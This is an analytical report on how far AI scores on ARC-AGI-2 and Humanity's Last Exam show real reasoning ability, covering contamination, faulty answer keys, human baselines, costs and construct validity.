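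The rules also allow some practice, since the public training puzzles exist to teach the format and the basic ideas. But the amount matters, because under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a solver that needs millions of puzzles to reach a given score is less intelligent than one that needs a few.

Some smaller models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did well on ARC-AGI-2 but poorly on HLE-Diamond. Specialised practice would produce this pattern, but so would general training in reasoning that helped with puzzles and added few facts.

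HLE has less of a format to learn than ARC-AGI-2, since its questions are ordinary academic ones with short answers. Practice on similar questions could still raise scores, but much of what a model learned from them would be the subject itself, such as algebraic topology.

### Public, hidden and rewritten puzzles

A model that had memorised public ARC-AGI-2 answers should do better on the public evaluation set than on the semi-private one. Land's system scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. Land attributes the gap to slight overfitting to the public puzzles, which he had used to tune the system.

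He gives two other possible reasons for the gap. In the semi-private test, OpenAI's models had no tools for running and correcting their programs, and the company's service was unstable. Both would have lowered the semi-private score even if the system had never seen a public puzzle. The gap is also well within the margin of error, which is about 11 points for the difference between these two scores on separate sets of 120 tasks. The scores are therefore consistent with a sizeable advantage on the public puzzles or with none.

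Land's system scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, and he says he used no ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in designing it. This is only a partial check on prior exposure, because he did use ARC-AGI-2's training puzzles, which Chollet and colleagues write include puzzles taken from ARC-AGI-1. The three commercial models inside his system may also have trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

The failures on the public set are more informative than the gap, because they show that the models hadn't memorised the whole set. Its answers are freely available, yet none of the system's candidate answers was right for 23 of the 167 test grids. In one of these puzzles, which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 all failed, coloured particles sit inside shapes that look like spaceships, and the solver has to move the particles to the nose of each ship.

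Researchers can also change how a puzzle looks without changing its rule. A model that had stored the answer as a particular grid of numbers should then fail. Land did something like this for practical reasons when he compared ways of writing the grids as text. Plain comma-separated numbers worked best, and a few compact formats, such as lists of coordinates, reduced performance by considerably more than the 10% or so lost with most poor choices. He attributes the larger losses to formats that are hard for a model to write, which would also hurt a model with no memory of the puzzles. Converting the grids into slightly distorted pictures produced the only correct answers for at least six test grids, so the models' skill evidently extends beyond the usual rows of digits.

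These comparisons test for remembered answers much better than for practice. Swapping the colours in a puzzle or turning the grid on its side makes a memorised answer wrong, but a model trained on millions of puzzles has probably been trained on every colour and orientation. To detect practice, an experiment would have to put the same ideas into a form that no model had trained on, such as strings of letters or the moves of an unfamiliar game, and check that people found the new version no harder.

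Unless the hidden puzzles leaked, the results on them show that the later models can solve ARC-style puzzles they haven't seen. GPT-6 Astra solved 95% of the semi-private set. NVARC practised on artificial puzzles and then solved 24% of a private set that no company has received. Chollet and colleagues call the success of reasoning models genuine progress and say that the models can adapt to tasks at some distance from what they know, but question how great that distance is.

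ARC Prize now recommends that designers make hidden tasks deliberately unlike the public ones. Its next test, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grid puzzles with small games whose goals the player has to discover. When it came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on it, although the best of them were solving roughly 70 to 85% of ARC-AGI-2. If familiarity with the format had helped the models on ARC-AGI-2, we would expect a fall like that. But the games also require exploration and planning, which the grid puzzles don't, so we can't tell from the size of the fall how much of an ARC-AGI-2 score came from practice.

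## How do wrong answer keys and near-perfect scores limit what a gain shows?

An estimated 15% to 26% or so of HLE questions have an official answer that is wrong, disputed or badly stated. These questions limit the highest score a model can legitimately reach to somewhere between 77% and 86%. They make real gains look smaller than they are, and they can't explain the big jumps. ARC-AGI-2's answers seem to be sound, but the best models now solve so many of its puzzles that it has almost no room left to show improvement.

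### How many of HLE's answers are wrong?

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, audited HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used independent experts and Crow, its AI agent for searching scientific papers (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the contradicted share as 29% and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

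The contradicted answers number about 95, less than 4% of the whole test. FutureHouse's rate may not hold for the rest of HLE, especially mathematics, where a reader can check an answer by deriving it.

Ríos traces the errors to the filter that let in only questions leading models had failed. A question with a wrong official answer passes this filter almost automatically, because the grader marks a correct solution as a mistake. If 3% of the 70,000 logged attempts had a wrong official answer, nearly all of those 2,100 would have been among the 13,000 that passed, and made up about 16% of them. The human reviewers then had only a few minutes per question to catch them.

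On an ordinary exam, a question that every model fails may have a wrong answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in LLMs, describes a recheck of every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The recheck found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. HLE admitted only questions that models had already failed, so those failures couldn't single out the bad questions. The method also misses any wrong key that matches the models' answers.

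*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes the HLE organisers' own estimate. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, then discussed apparent errors with the contributors until they reached a consensus. After the first round, they removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, such as open-ended ones and ones that relied on rounded numbers. A second round, on a new sample, gave an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. The journal article gives a sample size of 200 questions for each round, while Phan and colleagues give 300, so the estimate's margin of error is four or five points.

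The organisers also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, as FutureHouse had suggested, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence for the official answer that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. They add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm from the literature. Some multiple-choice questions also ask only for the most plausible option, whereas outside reviewers had looked for sources to support an open-ended answer.

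The argument for using several reviewers is good, and using them accounts for most of the gap between 18% and 29%. The appeal to unpublished experience is less convincing, because FutureHouse counted answers that papers contradicted, not ones that papers failed to mention. Also, if other specialists can't verify an answer, a model that gives a different one hasn't clearly made a mistake.

### What happened when researchers corrected the test

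In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those they compared. Outside experts judged each question's wording, answer and explanation separately, several AI models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts decided whether to approve it. They approved 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the flawed questions, and the in-house experts finalized repaired versions of 1,143. They left the remaining 689 as uncertain.

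More than 27% of HLE may be sound, because the team approved a question only if it had evidence that the question was sound. Its principle was that including a bad question does more harm than leaving out a good one. It attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so many questions in the humanities and engineering remained uncertain because nobody could settle them. Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. Among the mathematics questions that the team didn't approve at first, 66% had a faulty explanation but only 37% had a faulty answer.

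Some of the corrections look straightforward. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The official answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, and the team changed this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

Others are open to argument. One question is about speculative decoding, a way to speed up an LLM in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asks how often the target accepts a proposal if the same model plays both roles. The method accepts a proposed token $t$ with probability

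$$\min\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right),$$

which is exactly 1 when the two models are identical. But the official answer was "less than 1", because the two roles use different routines on the graphics chip and their results differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 1. An engineer who had watched the method run could defend the original answer, and this is just the sort of hands-on knowledge that HLE's organisers said they wanted to test.

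The team then ran eight models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, five times each. Their results table leaves out one of the eight, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. The last two columns below cover only the questions whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
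| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Each of the seven models gained between 8 and 12 points, and their ranking on the whole test stayed the same. Four of the other six gained more than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so the corrections don't seem to have favoured it. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from 4.6 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to 3.6 points ahead, though a lead of that size on a few hundred questions could be due to chance.

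These results also reveal how many of the scored questions changed. If a model does equally well on the unchanged questions both times, its whole gain must come from the changed ones. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points on the full test and 29.94 on the changed questions, so the share of questions changed is

$$\frac{7.78}{29.94}\approx 26\%.$$

The share has to be the same for every model, and five of the seven do give 26%. Qwen gives 24% and DeepSeek 29%, probably because of slips in the published figures. (Qwen's original scores are identical to those of Opus 4.5, and the paper's text gives Qwen a slightly larger gain, which would bring its share to 26%.)

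About 26% of the scored questions changed, while 46% of all questions were revised, so roughly two in five revisions must have affected only the explanation. The 26% only approximates the share of wrong answers, because it includes repairs to wording and notation that may not have changed the answer and excludes any errors among the 689 uncertain questions.

### Were the corrected questions easier?

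The weaker models did surprisingly well on the corrected questions. If 26% of the questions were corrected, Grok 4.1 Fast must have scored about 24% on the unchanged ones, yet it scored 43% on the corrected ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48% on the unchanged questions and 49% on the corrected ones. The corrected questions therefore separate good models from weaker ones much less than the unchanged ones do.

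The original filter may explain this. A question with a correct answer key had to be hard enough that the models of 2024 failed it, but an easy question could get in if its answer key was wrong, and correcting the key leaves an easy question in the benchmark.

The corrections may instead have shifted towards the answers that models tend to give. The team gave an AI model the earlier responses of other models and asked it to suggest repairs, and had another model choose among the suggestions. Zhai and colleagues write that the experts made the final decisions and treated the models' output only as supporting evidence. But if the suggestions influenced the experts, the new key would agree with the models more often whether or not it was right. A gain of 30 or 40 points on the corrected questions is therefore weak evidence that the corrections are accurate.

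### How wrong answers shrink a gain

Before the corrections, the seven models matched the official answer on 8% to 20% of the questions that later changed. A model may have guessed the answer on a multiple-choice question, which works one time in five if there are five options. It may also have made the same mistake as the contributor, learned that mistake from the same source, or memorised the official answer. Another possibility is that the official answer was right and the auditors were wrong.

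The stronger models matched these answers more often than the weaker ones. If every answer had been plainly wrong, greater ability should have made a match less likely. So either some of the original answers were probably correct, or the newer models had memorised more of them. Exact-answer questions could help distinguish these explanations. A model is very unlikely to guess one particular wrong number by luck, so a list of such matches would be one of the few ways outsiders can test for memorisation.

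A simple formula shows what faulty questions do to a score. Let $e$ be the share of faulty questions, $a$ the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and $m$ the rate at which it matches the official answer on the faulty ones. Then

$$\text{observed score}=(1-e)\,a+e\,m.$$

With $e=0.2$ and $m=0.1$, the scores come out like this:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 42% |
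| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 82% |

A true gain of 20 points, from 50% to 70%, appears as a gain of 16, from 42% to 58%. As long as $m$ stays the same, wrong answer keys shrink every gain by a fifth but can't create one. The 16.7-point rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro would then correspond to about 21 points on the sound questions.

Wrong answers in the key can add to a gain only if the newer model matches more of them. If the share it matches, $m$, rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the score would rise by four points with no improvement on the sound questions. Zhai and colleagues' results allow a rough check for Claude. On the original test, Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 9 points. About 1.5 of those points came from the questions that were later changed, which make up 26% of the test and on which Opus 4.6 matched the official answer 5.8 percentage points more often. The other 7.5 came from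 questions whose wording and answer the team left alone. After the corrections, the lead was still 8 points.

### How close is HLE to its ceiling?

The last row of the table shows the ceiling, the score of a model that answers every sound question correctly. As models approach it, faults in the test account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes. If a fifth of the questions are faulty and a model matches the answer key on a tenth of those, it loses 18 points to faulty questions regardless of its ability. Those 18 points are about a fifth of what a model misses when it scores 8%, but nearly half when it scores 61%. A benchmark can therefore saturate well below 100%.

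Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% on the text-only questions in September 2026. The gap between that score and the ceiling depends on which estimate of the answer-key errors is correct. The table again assumes that the model matches a tenth of the faulty answers.

| Source of the estimate | Faulty share | Ceiling | Opus 5.5 on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' expert disagreement rate | 15.4% | 86% | 71% |
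| Questions changed in *HLE-Verified* | 26% | 77% | 79% |

HLE isn't saturated on either estimate, but the room for improvement is between 15 and 25 points, not 39. If a later model scored 90% on the original questions, there would be reason to suspect that it had memorised official answers or that the auditors had overestimated the errors.

The organisers announced HLE-Rolling partly to give researchers a benchmark to switch to once models reached the "noise ceiling" of the original. The newer HLE-Diamond may have a higher ceiling if its selection of 1,000 questions left out many of the faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 80.2% on HLE-Diamond sets only a loose limit on how many remain. If the model's answers match the answer key on a tenth of the faulty questions, those questions can make up no more than 22% of the set.

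Other benchmarks have similar problems. Models passed 90% on Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, the exam that HLE was built to replace, and Zhai and colleagues cite research on errors in its answer key too. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix bugs in real software, and automatic tests check the results. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of its problems, mostly ones that models kept failing, and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark and are concentrated among those that still seemed to distinguish between models.

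Epoch AI built and runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026, it fixed errors in 42% of them. Three months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest group, and Epoch AI declared that group saturated. If the errors had remained, scores might have levelled off much lower, and people could have mistaken flaws in the test for a limit of AI.

### ARC-AGI-2 above 90%

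Wrong answer keys are much less of a concern on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize accepted a task for evaluation only after at least two people had independently reached its official answer. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, and a model has practically no chance of matching a wrong grid by luck, so unless the answers leaked, no more than about 4% of the puzzles can be faulty.

The ceiling is therefore close to 100%, and the leading models have almost reached it. GPT-6.2's score corresponds to 115 of the 120 tasks. A successor could solve at most five more, but a lead of six is needed to rule out chance, so even a perfect score wouldn't be clearly better on this test. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.0% in September, leaving 12 tasks unsolved and some room for a successor to show an improvement.

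Small gains near the top are also poor evidence that progress has slowed. After GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, no later model could gain more than 7.5 points, however capable it was. The benchmark can still show whether a small or cheap model has caught up with the leaders, as it did with Inkling 2 Small, but it can no longer measure how far the leaders have moved ahead.

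## Does a high score mean that models match people?

The best models now score much higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the average person did in ARC Prize's study. We don't know whether they also do better than an able person with plenty of time, because nobody has published such a person's score on the whole test. ARC Prize lists a human score of 100% beside the models' results, but that is the combined score of a group of about 400 people, and the way ARC Prize chose the puzzles guaranteed it. HLE's organisers have published no human score, and nobody has identified a study that supports the claim that experts get about 90%.

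### The ARC-AGI-2 human study

Between November 2024 and May 2025, ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public in San Diego. After a short survey and a tutorial, each person worked alone at a computer in a conference room with up to 34 participants at a time. Chollet and colleagues report 515 sessions of 90 minutes, so some people came more than once. ARC Prize paid participants $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved.

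The software gave each person a random selection of tasks. Any task that someone looked at for more than five seconds counted as attempted. The participants made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, with a median time of 2.3 minutes, and 8,277 of the attempts succeeded.

Some people were much faster and more accurate than others, and faster people tended to be more accurate. Performance had no clear relationship with occupation or with experience in mathematics, programming or puzzles. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving, although people's ratings of their own puzzle skills are a crude measure.

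### Five figures for "human level"

The study produced several percentages, and writers have used more than one of them as the human score.

| Figure | What it counts | Comparable with a model's score? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks on which at least two people solved at least one test grid | No |
| 75% | Successful attempts, aggregated by task | No, probably too high |
| 66% | Attempted test grids solved, apparently on the tasks that ARC Prize kept | Roughly, but probably too high |
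| 62% | Attempted test grids solved, including those of rejected tasks | Roughly |
| 60% | Average result on the semi-private set, as given at launch | Yes, the closest match |

The gap between 75% and 66% probably comes from how the attempts are averaged. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try a hard one and five solve it. The average of the two puzzles' success rates is 75%, but only seven of the 12 attempts (58%) succeeded.

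Both figures also seem to include the public training set, where ARC Prize put the tasks that most people solved easily. Including these easier tasks can make a big difference. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) covers attempts by more than 1,700 people at the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. In the 2024 preprint, the average score was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles.

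ARC Prize (2025) reported the 60% alongside the 100% in its launch announcement. The 60% is based on the same semi-private tasks as the models' verified scores, with the same two tries allowed. The comparison is imperfect because ARC Prize didn't explain in the announcement how it calculated the average, and testing continued for two more months.

Models passed all four averages within about three months. The best verified score was still 54% in December 2025, and by February 2026 three models were well above every average in the table. Using a different average therefore hardly changes when models overtook people. Using the panel's 100% instead of an average matters much more, because no model has reached it.

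### Where the 100% comes from

ARC Prize kept only the tasks that at least two people had solved, so the panel's score on them had to be 100%. A panel of AI models would likewise score 100% on HLE if its organisers kept only the questions that at least two of the models had answered correctly.

The rule doesn't require most people to be able to solve a task. If each of $n$ people has a chance $q$ of solving it, the chance that at least two of them do is

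$$1-(1-q)^n-nq(1-q)^{n-1}.$$

Each task had between two and ten testers. With ten testers, a task that 60% of people can solve is almost certain to pass. A task that only 20% can solve passes 62% of the time, and one that 10% can solve passes 26% of the time.

Luck in the testing also makes the kept tasks look easier than they are. Among kept tasks that only 10% of people can solve, an average of 23% of the testers would have succeeded, more than twice the true rate. A new group of people would therefore probably score somewhat lower on the kept tasks than the original testers did.

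The rule for people is also more lenient than the one for models. When a task had several test grids, two people could qualify it for the benchmark by each solving one of them, but Chollet and colleagues give a model credit only if it solves them all.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed*, calls the leaderboard misleading for listing the 100%. It compares that figure with the 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1, which was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. Chollet and colleagues write that people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, while every ARC-AGI-2 task takes some deliberate thought. A reader comparing the two percentages could easily conclude instead that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people.

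The post argues that ARC Prize's own paper implies a human score of about 48%. It also points out that tasks most people can't solve can pass the selection by chance, so AI could approach 100% even if people average around 50%. GPT-6.2 has since come close to 100%, with a score of 95.8%.

ARC Prize doesn't appear to have replied to the post. In its defence, it published the 60% alongside the 100% from the start. It also kept the two-solver rule for its next test, and *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the result as "human solvability of 100% of environments". "Solvability" is a better description than a score, because the rule shows only that a task is possible for people, not that people in general can do it.

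ARC Prize could make the comparison more equal by comparing the panel of people with a panel of models. Land's system gives a rough idea of how such a panel would score, since at least one of its candidate answers was right for 86% of the public test grids.

### What one person might score

Nobody in the study could have taken the whole test in one session. Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes per task, so 120 tasks would take more than five hours, or about ten hours using the slower figure ARC Prize gave later.

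If a typical participant attempted all 120 tasks, they would probably solve between half and two-thirds of them, and might solve more without the time limit. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they had a reason to give up on hard ones. Instead of spending ten more minutes on one puzzle, they could try about three others and earn about $10 on average. Most people worked through the tasks in order, as instructed, so it isn't clear how many acted on this incentive.

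A very able person might score far above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, the two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, while online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. If the spread is similar on ARC-AGI-2, the best people could still match or outscore the best models.

Judging by the models' scores, ambiguous puzzles are probably only a minor reason for people's modest average. ARC Prize acknowledges that certain tasks are ambiguous by design and gives this as one reason for allowing two tries. If some tasks had three equally good answers, a solver that had to guess which two to submit would fail a third of those tasks, however capable it was. GPT-6.2 failed only 4.2% of all tasks, so no more than about 13% of them could be like that, unless the model had learned which answers the designers tend to prefer. People must have failed most of the tasks they missed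 because they found them hard.

### Cost and time

ARC Prize puts the cost of the human panel at $17 per task. The figure mostly reflects the cost of getting people to attend, since only 70% of those who registered turned up. ARC Prize believes the true cost limit for people is probably between $2 and $5 per task, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that range.

Judging from the study's totals, the $17 appears to be the cost per solved task. An average session covered 26 test grids, or about 19 tasks, of which the participant solved about 12. The attendance fee and the $5 rewards come to $15 to $18 per solved task, or $9 to $11 per attempted task. Models' costs, by contrast, are averaged over all tasks, solved or not.

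The comparison is fairer if it uses cost per solved task for both people and models. In the leaderboard that Land reproduces, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, or about $3.60 per solved task. That is a fifth of the human figure and within the range that ARC Prize considers the human limit. Land's own system cost about $53 per solved task, three times the human figure.

The $17 for participants and the $1.90 for GPT-5.2 are prices, so they depend on local wages and on what AI companies choose to charge. They also leave out the participants' earlier learning and the model's training, while Chollet's definition of intelligence is about how efficiently a system learns.

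In time, the competition's average limit of three minutes per task is close to the 2.7 minutes that people took.

### How well do people do on Humanity's Last Exam?

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes "a marked gap" between LLMs and "the expert human frontier". Texas A&M (2026) quotes Tung Nguyen, a contributor, as saying that the gap between AI and human intelligence "remains wide". But the organisers measured only the models, and they haven't reported giving HLE to any group of people under set conditions.

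The closest thing to such a test was the organisers' audit of the official answers, in which students solved samples of the questions. Its disagreement rate of 15.4% measures doubts about the official answers, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a human score. A student who got a question wrong and then accepted the author's explanation wouldn't have added to the rate.

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) says that experts score about 90% "in their respective domains" but gives no source. The earliest version of the claim found in a search is from August 2025, in *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam*, a blog post by Bronsdon (2025) for a company that sells tools for testing AI. Bronsdon credits the figure to the benchmark's own research findings, but the organisers' article contains no such finding.

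The blog post is also inconsistent. Bronsdon attributes the 90% to graduate students in one place and to experts in another. He puts the best models below 30%, then writes that GPT-4 and Claude exceed 80% on the same questions. Live Science may have taken its figure from somewhere else, but there is no reason to use it until someone produces a study that supports it.

An expert score of 90% is also implausible because so many of HLE's official answers are wrong or disputed that even a perfect solver would probably score between 77% and 86%. Experts could reach 90% only if they shared many of the question writers' mistakes, or if the audits overestimated the number of errors.

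An individual would do far worse than that on the whole test, because HLE's questions come from more than a hundred subjects. A specialist whose subject supplies 1% of the questions, and who gets nine-tenths of those right, would earn 0.9 points from them. Blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions from other subjects would add at most five more points, for a total of just under 6%. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when HLE came out, so it probably beat most individual experts, even though people were citing its score at the time as evidence of how far AI trailed them.

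Mathematicians would have an advantage on Humanity's Last Exam, since their subject makes up 41% of it. A mathematician who answered half of the mathematics questions correctly and guessed on the rest of the exam would score about 23%. Even that is optimistic, given how many specialties the mathematics questions cover. GPT-5 scored higher than that in August 2025.

At the other extreme, all the contributors together would score 100%, because they wrote the official answers. The ARC-AGI-2 panel score is the same kind of figure. The "expert human frontier" in the organisers' article is best understood as what at least one person knows about each question.

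Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% on the text-only questions is therefore almost certainly higher than any individual could score, but well below what the contributors could score together. The model could also be worse than a good specialist in every subject. Live Science quotes Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist who contributed a question, as saying that doing well on HLE is necessary, though not sufficient, for a machine to have reached "true intelligence", but no human would meet that requirement.

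A useful human baseline would come from specialists answering questions they hadn't written, in their own fields. They would need a fixed time limit and a rule about looking things up, since models have separate scores with and without web search. With three specialists per question and an hour for each attempt, a sample of 200 questions would take 600 hours of expert time.

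## Do models solve the tasks by the reasoning the tests are meant to measure?

Models often solve the tasks by the intended reasoning, but scores don't show how often. When researchers asked three leading models of 2025 to explain their answers to ARC-style puzzles, 19% to 27% of the correct answers came with a rule that the designers hadn't intended or that didn't fit the examples. Studies from late 2026 found that newer models still struggle to apply a puzzle's rule consistently or use it in other ways. Humanity's Last Exam mixes questions that require derivation with questions about obscure facts, and its scores don't separate the two.

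A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies the idea to AI benchmarks, psychologists developed it for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Reasoning is also hard to observe directly.

One way to check construct validity is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning. If several benchmarks measure it, their scores should largely agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). HLE and ARC-AGI-2 rank models differently, as a test of knowledge and a test of fluid intelligence should. But agreement among ARC-style tests would be weak evidence of validity, because practice with coloured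 grids could raise scores on all of them. Looking at how models reach their answers is more informative.

### The rules behind correct answers

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studies this with ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that are meant to be easy for people. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and each puzzle has three test grids. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported a large gap between people and GPT-4 on these puzzles.

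*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, asking each model to state its rule in words as well as produce the grid. It then sorted the rules into three kinds. Intended rules use the idea the designers had in mind, unintended rules fit all the demonstrations but rely on something else, and incorrect rules don't fit the demonstrations. The models were given the grids as either numbers or images, while the humans saw only images. Both the models and the humans had one attempt per grid.

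The table gives the results for models with medium reasoning effort and access to Python. The last two columns cover only correct grids, using the text version for models and the image version for people.

| Solver | Correct, text | Correct, images | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
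| People | – | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the fewest cells relative to the size of the box around them. This rule worked on all the demonstrations and would have worked on all three test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were dense. Other unintended rules used the numbers that stand for colours. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two.

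A model may not have used the rule it stated to find its answer. The researchers checked whether the stated rules at least matched the grids, and more than 90% did. Classifying the rules also took some judgement. When four people independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed about 85% of the time on average.

The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Leaving those out raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If every unclassified rule was unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the grids as numbers. If they had, they might have used number patterns too, but the researchers note that nobody has tested this.

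The published percentages also imply that unintended rules were much less reliable. o3 produced the right grid 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures are almost identical. This is somewhat reassuring about very high scores, because if unintended rules failed as often on ARC-AGI-2, a model that scored 95% could have used them on at most about 11% of the puzzles. The real limit is higher, because ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts and a model with more practice may have learned more reliable unintended rules.

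When the models were given the grids as images, their accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40% of the grids but got only 29% right. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and got 5.8% right. The models often misread the images, including the size of the grid.

### Using the same rule in other ways

The closest thing to a repetition with 2026 models comes from the same group. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Instead of grading explanations, they gave the models five further tasks for each puzzle:

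- Write a program that carries out the rule.
- Judge whether each of five new examples follows the rule.
- Invent a new example.
- Repair a faulty example without changing too much of it.
- Work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five checks on 38% to 58% of them. Kimi solved the fewest ordinary puzzles, 63%, yet did as well as Claude on the five checks. No model passed all five checks on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote.

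Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five checks. A solver with a 90% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Much of the rest may come from models giving inconsistent answers to the same check. When the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every check, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different checks and in 20.2% of trials with one check repeated five times. So most of these failures would probably have appeared even if the model had used the rule in the same way each time. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and might have done better with more.

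Beger and colleagues argue that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. Their evidence is that when a model wrote a correct program but failed another check, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. But a wrong answer almost has to disagree with a correct program, so this figure adds little. A more useful question is whether people who solve a puzzle fail the other checks less often than models do. The researchers didn't run a formal study of people, and many people who could solve the puzzles couldn't write a program at all.

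In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply a rule reliably. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, each with ten test grids, and ran models that anyone can download. The best of these, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Some of the failures could be slips rather than wrong rules, since a model that found every rule but had a 10% chance of error on each grid would solve all ten on only 35% of puzzles. Still, most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have only one or two test grids, which is too few to distinguish a rule that always works from one that often does.

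The researchers also looked for signs of abstraction inside the models. A language model converts what it reads into long lists of numbers, and researchers can measure how similar two puzzles' lists are. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to have similar lists even when their rules differed. A puzzle's list was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to have some general representation of these operations, but Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that it uses this representation to find its answers.

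### Fluid intelligence, or search and practice?

Chollet and colleagues at ARC Prize credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", but only on tasks whose broader subject was covered in training. They argue that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way. The models' dependence on knowledge would explain why GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles when Mitchell's group replaced the digits in the grids with symbols such as "&" and "@".

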